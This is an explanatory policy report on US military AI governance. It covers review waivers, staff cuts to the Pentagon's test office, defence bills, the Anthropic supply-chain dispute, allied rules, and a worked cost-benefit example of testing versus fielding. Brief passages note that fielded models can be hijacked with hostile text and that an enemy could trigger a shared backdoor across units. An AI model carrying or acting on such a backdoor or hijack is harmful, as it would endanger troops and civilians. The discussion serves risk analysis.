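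Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the Pentagon with taking the need for policies seriously but called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

### Three kinds of waiver

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the defence secretary to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days which weapon received a waiver, why, and how long the waiver should last, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection of AI laws.

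NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads may allow exceptions. The loosest waiver rules are those for test requirements.

| What is waived | Who decides | Time limit | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Deputy defence secretary | None fixed, but the notice must give the expected duration | Congressional defence committees, within 30 days |
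| The duty to drop a company under NSPM-11 | Agency, under its own waiver process | One year | Two White House advisers, within 30 days |
| A non-statutory requirement under the January strategy | Barrier Removal Board | None stated | Nobody named |

A testing requirement can matter as much as the choice of supplier. If the board waives the independent test set for a launcher classifier, the people who later rely on the classifier and whoever approves its next version need to know. If the waiver expired after six months, someone would have to ask whether there had since been time to run the test.

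### Cuts to the test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function the law doesn't require and cut its staff. GAO published its review of the results on 30 June 2026.

Figures for the cuts vary because some are for posts and others for people. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, and 30 posts afterwards. A breakdown by area that GAO published lists 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The 37 posts missing from the May figure may have belonged to two directorates that the office abolished. The figures of 30 and 45 are for authorised posts, so fewer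 civilians may have been at work, and they exclude military staff.

The office's workload also shrank, but by less than its staffing. It oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. That is about two programmes per authorised post before the cuts, almost six when staffing was lowest and almost four after the partial recovery. Some programmes left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

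Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Military Times reported gaps in knowledge of electronic warfare, where the Pentagon expects AI to be useful. The office recovered fastest in other areas, and its cyber programme was back to nine of its ten posts by January.

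AI programmes may be especially likely to escape the office's attention. The "middle tier", a fast route for buying new technology, falls outside the office's formal mandate, and as of February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on it. Some staff worried that the armed services could choose this route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require.

Hegseth justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant work slowing the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he said of the wider policy, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops do face danger while they wait years for a weapon. GAO identified a greater risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops because of the cuts. Such a case would be hard to find because the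 people who would have documented the fault have left. Congress had asked the office to report on the effects within 60 days of passing a spending law, but the office hadn't done so by May 2026.

### The defence acts

Much of the law on military AI is in the defence authorisation acts that Congress passes every year. The fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers, a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, and work on AI sandboxes. These provisions mostly order the Pentagon to create rules or report to Congress. The framework could become a demanding standard, but Congress let the Pentagon decide what counts as a pass.

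Lawmakers proposed firmer limits for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate committee draft that would regulate autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft would also require the Pentagon to assess whether using AI erodes "essential warfighter skills", a loss that also makes a pilot project hard to end. The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to update its directive to address many of the same issues, but it left more of the details to the department, which could later rewrite them.

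By mid-October, the full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill and the Senate committee had approved its own, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. That month, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to include strong AI rules in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reported that some differences remained.

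GAO had asked whether the test office's deputy directors should hold senior rank again, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data so that it doesn't depend on a contractor's. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) addresses both issues, with sections on the deputies and a test repository. It also includes a trial of automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems. The act and the Banks–Gillibrand proposal on incident reports from AI suppliers were both still bills.

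### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and gave the company an ultimatum in February 2026. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. Neither side gave way, and Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk.

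The Pentagon's first argument is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. Commanders also can't plan an operation around a tool if its supplier might object to how they use it. On this view, a company may advise the government about its model's weaknesses, but the state sets the limits on lawful military action.

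The case for the company is that a supplier doesn't have to sell its product for every purpose, and that its engineers know better than most buyers where a model fails. "Lawful" may also be a weak limit, because no US statute bans autonomous weapons and the main rule on them is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. A contract term is one of the few limits that the Pentagon can't remove by itself.

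Both arguments have gaps. If every supplier set its own limits, soldiers might have to work with a different list of forbidden uses for each model. If the Pentagon objected only to Anthropic's terms, it could have bought from a competitor. Declaring a company a supply-chain risk goes further, because it can also keep other contractors from using the company's products in their Pentagon work.

Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).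 On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The judges were deciding how the government may treat a supplier it distrusts, so neither ruling settles how much autonomy a weapon should have.

### Britain, NATO and international rules

JSP 936, Britain's main rulebook for military AI, is an internal Ministry of Defence policy, like a Pentagon directive, so ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament. It covers AI throughout defence, including decision-support systems, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. A British version of Maven would therefore need an assessment under JSP 936, even though it would not fire weapons. The policy also requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI, and requires more senior approval for riskier projects.

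The wording on human control differs too. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, compares the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. None of these phrases defines "appropriate", so commanders can treat a missile attack differently from a planned strike on a building. But the vagueness also makes a breach hard to prove, and a headquarters could not use any of the phrases to decide whether four minutes per target is enough.

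NATO's principles also include being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The alliance can't enforce this on its members, who each approve and stop their own systems. In a joint operation, one ally might suspend a tool after a bad strike while another kept using it, so allies should agree beforehand on who can suspend a shared tool.

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to conduct legal reviews to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain is bound by it. The United States isn't, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, which for an AI weapon depends on its error rates and on where forces use it. Tests in open desert would be weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in a city,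 and retraining the model could make even the desert results out of date. States don't have to publish their reviews. It is also unsettled whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare", the terms used in Article 36.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The United Nations had hoped for a ban on fully autonomous ones by 2026, but governments still disagree even about definitions, as Just Security notes. The separate REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits produce voluntary commitments. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a document on human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command. Britain was among them, but the United States and China were not.

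## The case for moving fast and the case for waiting

The Pentagon bases its argument for speed on the rivalry between the United States and China. The Department of War's January strategy concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't quantify either risk or define alignment, which usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users want. The US Navy has since adopted the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that barriers, including testing, "are now treated as operational risks" (Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

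The argument has four premises: rivals are adopting AI, delay costs lives, models improve through use, and old procedures suit systems that don't change.

### Rivals are adopting AI

Researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of public procurement requests from China's armed forces. According to The Decoder, the requests show that Beijing is testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking, cyber defence and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. Stanley told Congress that the Chinese state had invested an estimated $150–300 billion in energy and computing for AI in recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment.

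That comparison leaves out private money. In the same testimony, Stanley put private spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025. Procurement requests also show what an army wants to buy, but not whether those systems work. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* records doubt that leadership in technology automatically brings military advantage.

Supporters of speed can also use this last point, since an army gains little from the best models if its staff can't get them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026) calls scale China's strength and "bureaucratic friction" America's weakness. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability, not on who fields the most advanced system first. But broad adoption requires trained users and testers as well as quick deliveries. The Pentagon would gain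 nothing by fielding a classifier that mistakes clinics for depots, even if China had already fielded one.

### Delay costs lives

During the Iran war, US Air Force special operations troops used AI "bots" to convert top-secret intelligence to a secret classification within seconds, so they could share it more easily with drone operators on the ground. Lieutenant General Michael Conley described this to Congress, according to SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*. A Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Official records probably understate the harm from delay. If a soldier dies because a warning arrived an hour late, nobody will record slow software approval as a cause.

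However, these examples measure time saved, not lives saved. A submarine that needs a week to reach its patrol area may gain little from having its plan six days early. Critics at a September hearing in Washington also warned that AI targeting could outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Supporters could reply that nobody can count ambushes that didn't happen, and that little military equipment would pass a test that required such a count. That is fair, but a headquarters could record how often information arrived early enough to change a decision. The premise is most convincing for tools that warn or protect troops already in danger.

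### Models improve through use

The original idea behind Project Maven was to use computer vision to scan drone video. Stanley called this "correct but insufficient", because analysts were still moving between slides and eight disconnected screens. Maven's engineers made more progress once they worked beside the users and built the software around how those users made decisions. They would not have learned to do this from a laboratory test of the vision model. The January strategy calls for the same approach everywhere, with feedback from operators "within days not years".

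But users can report only the faults they notice. They will complain about a frozen screen within minutes, but they won't know that a clinic has been labelled as a depot until someone checks. Use may therefore improve a tool's convenience much faster than its accuracy. Stanley also described Maven's development as a seven-year journey, which weakens the case for 30-day deadlines.

The reply is that analysts could use Maven during much of that time, whereas traditional programmes often delivered software that Stanley called "obsolete upon arrival". But an army can learn how accurate a tool is without relying on it, by running it alongside analysts who don't see its output. It also has to measure the right thing. The Navy's new strategy tracks "Mean Time to Effect", the time from capturing new data to a concrete military response. As The Decoder describes it, this measure would improve as much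 from a fast mistake as from a fast success.

### Old procedures suit systems that don't change

The strongest premise in the case for moving fast is that the military approves software too slowly. Courtney, a serving Navy officer, found that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software, compared with the strategy's 30-day target for new models. The Army also needs a separate assessment before it can move a tool from an office network to devices in the field. If a developer released a new model every three months, a model that took six months to approve would be two versions out of date when troops first used it.

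Even critics of the strategy accept much of this. Kane and Chaudhry write that the non-statutory barriers the Pentagon removed were "long overdue for removal", and that "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete for generative models. But if a system keeps changing, that is a reason to test it repeatedly rather than less. Courtney notes that the Barrier Removal Board handles obstacles case by case and doesn't create a permanent process for one service to accept a model that another has certified.

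A defender of the 2025 reforms might answer that offices have little reason to build a faster process while the slow one is still required. The record so far only partly supports this argument. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers authorised on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it didn't add evaluation infrastructure, staff or legal capacity to match.

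### Rare failures are unseen before they happen

The case for waiting starts with the risk that a system may have faults nobody has found yet. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, defended independent testers in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). "You need to keep people honest," he said, because a programme's managers and builders may not admit that they tested it badly. The article cites the viewing system on the KC-46 tanker aircraft, which didn't work as intended and needed a substantial redesign. The example shows how expensive a late discovery can be, but it also supports the case for moving fast, because the problem arose while the test office still had its full staff.

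Tests also miss rare failures. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, so an army that insists on proof may wait indefinitely. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told the magazine that the test office added value but was "burdensome", and that scaling it back "might make some sense". A year later, *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Kendall had used those words when comparing machines with human operators.

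Independent testers can still find common faults early and check whether a trial was well designed. Greg Zacharias, the test office's former chief scientist, predicted that the staff remaining after the 2025 cuts would "unquestionably fail at their mission". A year later GAO found a greater risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case, so the evidence doesn't yet support his certainty.

### An enemy exploits haste

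The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* warns that adopting AI too quickly, without safeguards, could expose weaknesses to adversaries. A patient attacker most wants an army to skip the slowest checks, such as tracing where training data came from. If each of the eight suppliers released four models a year, evaluators would have to assess 32, or one every 11 days.

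Updating slowly also helps an enemy. Older models are often easier to hijack with hostile text, and an attacker has longer to practise on a model that stays in service for a year. Updating quickly does not give the same advantage against poisoned data, so an army could install a developer's security improvements quickly and still retrain on field data slowly.

### Troops abandon tools that fail them

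Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing defeats its own purpose, because troops bypass systems they don't trust. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Collins (2026), in *Army Intelligence’s CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps*, reported that the Army's intelligence AI chief, Mario Roberts, wanted faster adoption but acknowledged early missteps and gaps in skills.

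Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told SecurityWeek that the public often underestimates how cautious the military is. Commanders want to avoid friendly fire and civilian deaths, so they have their own reasons to reject a bad tool. But they can only be cautious about faults they know of, and experiments on automation bias suggest that many people keep following a machine when it is wrong. Troops might drop a good tool after one embarrassing error, or keep using a bad one because its answers sound confident. Of the three premises for caution, the least certain is therefore that troops will abandon a tool after it fails.

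### A worked example

Suppose a system saves two lives a month, and a three-month test would delay it. Without the test, there is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden fault will kill 100 people. All of these numbers are invented. Testing first saves lives on average if

(p₀ − p₁) × D > s × t

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of the disaster without and with the test, D is the number of deaths it would cause, s is the number of lives the system saves each month and t is the length of the test in months.

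The delay causes six deaths. If the test cuts the chance of disaster to 2 per cent, it prevents eight deaths in expectation (0.08 × 100), two more than the delay causes. If it cuts the chance only to 4 per cent, it prevents six, the same number the delay causes.

| Change to the example | Lives lost by waiting | Expected lives saved by the test | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (risk falls from 10% to 2%) | 6 | 8 | Test |
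| Risk falls only to 4% | 6 | 6 | Even |
| Operators stop the failure after 20 deaths | 6 | 1.6 | Field |
| Ten units use it; all stop after the first disaster | 60 | 8 | Field |
| Ten units use it; all fail at once | 60 | 80 | Test |

The third row shows that reversibility reduces the value of a long test, because operators can halt a failure early. Scale can favour either moving fast or waiting. Ten units save ten times as many lives as one, and if the first disaster warns the other nine, the total loss stays at 100. But if an enemy activates the same backdoor in all ten on the same night, without warning, the loss also grows tenfold.

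The probabilities are the hardest numbers to estimate. Suppose experts think the initial risk is equally likely to be 1 or 19 per cent, and that the test would remove four-fifths of it either way. The average is still 10 per cent, so the full test still saves a net two lives. But if a two-week check, costing one life, could reveal which figure was right, the army could field the system in the first case and finish the test in the second. That would save about four lives on average:

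½ × (−1) + ½ × (15.2 − 6) = 4.1

A short investigation can therefore be worth more than either fielding at once or always running the full test.

People with a stake in the decision can also change the answer by changing their guess about the initial risk. If that risk is below 6 per cent, no three-month test is worth the delay in this example, even if it removes the risk entirely. By the 3/n rule, an army would need to have fielded about 50 comparable systems without a disaster to show that the risk is that low, and no army is likely to have 50. The Pentagon's sentence about imperfect alignment amounts to a claim that waiting usually does more harm than testing prevents. That may be true of many tools, but it can't be true of all of them regardless of the numbers.

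### Sorting uses by severity and reversibility

An army can move fast with some AI systems and wait on others. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes that NSPM-11 treats speed and safety as parallel processes rather than steps to complete in turn. Whether the parallel approach works depends on how bad an error would be and whether someone could undo it in time.

| | Someone can undo the error in time | Nobody can undo the error |
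|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Drafting memos: field now and check a sample | Deleting duplicate supply records: make a backup, then field |
| **Severe harm** | Ordering blood for a hospital a week ahead: field, with a person confirming each order | Labelling buildings for a strike list: test first |

For memos, testing can continue while people use the tool. For a strike list, a test that finishes after the strike is too late.

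Conley's bots, which lower the classification of reports, belong with the severe, irreversible uses of AI, even though they never select a target. If a bot leaves in a detail that identifies an informant, the disclosure cannot be undone. This risk is easy to overlook because lowering a report's classification sounds like one of the "mundane tasks" that special operations officials told SecurityWeek AI could reduce.

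Engineers can sometimes make an AI system's mistakes easier to reverse. If software holds each supply order for 24 hours and alerts a clerk, the clerk can cancel a mistaken order before it ships. Such a delay is useless against an incoming missile. In that kind of emergency, two people might die each day that the military waits to deploy a system, instead of two each month, and a commander could reasonably accept a much less thorough test.

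Preferably, someone other than the tool's sponsor should do the sorting, because the sponsor has an interest in calling it low-risk. Courtney proposes a tiered certification pathway, which could make the sorting a formal step. The Pentagon may lack the staff for it. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarised a GAO audit that found nearly half of the department's responsible-AI plan unfinished. Its main coordinating council had also gone months without meeting.

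### The demonstrations due in July 2026

Outsiders can partly check whether the Pentagon has kept to the January strategy's schedule. The strategy named seven "pace-setting projects" and required the units that would take them over to give initial demonstrations within six months, by 9 July. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

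| Project | Aim | Published progress |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways to fight with and against AI, including drone swarms | Demonstrations in January and June |
| Agent Network | Agents for battle management | Launched; first targeting agents due within a year |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations | Launched; no results given |
| Open Arsenal | Turning intelligence into weapons within hours | Launched; no results given |
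| Project Grant | More active deterrence | Launched; no results given |
| GenAI.mil | Language models for all staff | In wide use |
| Enterprise Agents | Agents for office work | Launched; no separate results given |

Kane and Chaudhry's verdict may be too sweeping for Swarm Forge. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that one operator had used three types of armed drone to strike targets almost simultaneously. The report appeared six days after Hegseth signed the strategy, so the strategy can hardly have produced the result. In March, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned a larger event, called Crucible, for June. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, counted 25 companies chosen to take part, and Lockheed Martin says its swarm software was shown there. It is unclear whether a showcase by companies counts as a demonstration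 by the units that would use the drones.

CDAO also says that Swarm Forge took new drone capabilities from development to fielded use in 90 days, but it gives no figures for how well the drones worked.

GenAI.mil is the clearest case of wide adoption, although it opened a month before the strategy. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported 1.7 million users as early as July, so the same total from an official in late September was probably out of date.

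A missed deadline weakens the claim that removing barriers would quickly produce working systems. It doesn't refute the case for speed, since some results may be secret and six months is short for a new weapon. A critic in Inkstick complained that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. This is slightly unfair, because the strategy also asks for measures of mission impact. But neither Stanley's testimony nor CDAO's list gives an error rate for any of the seven projects.
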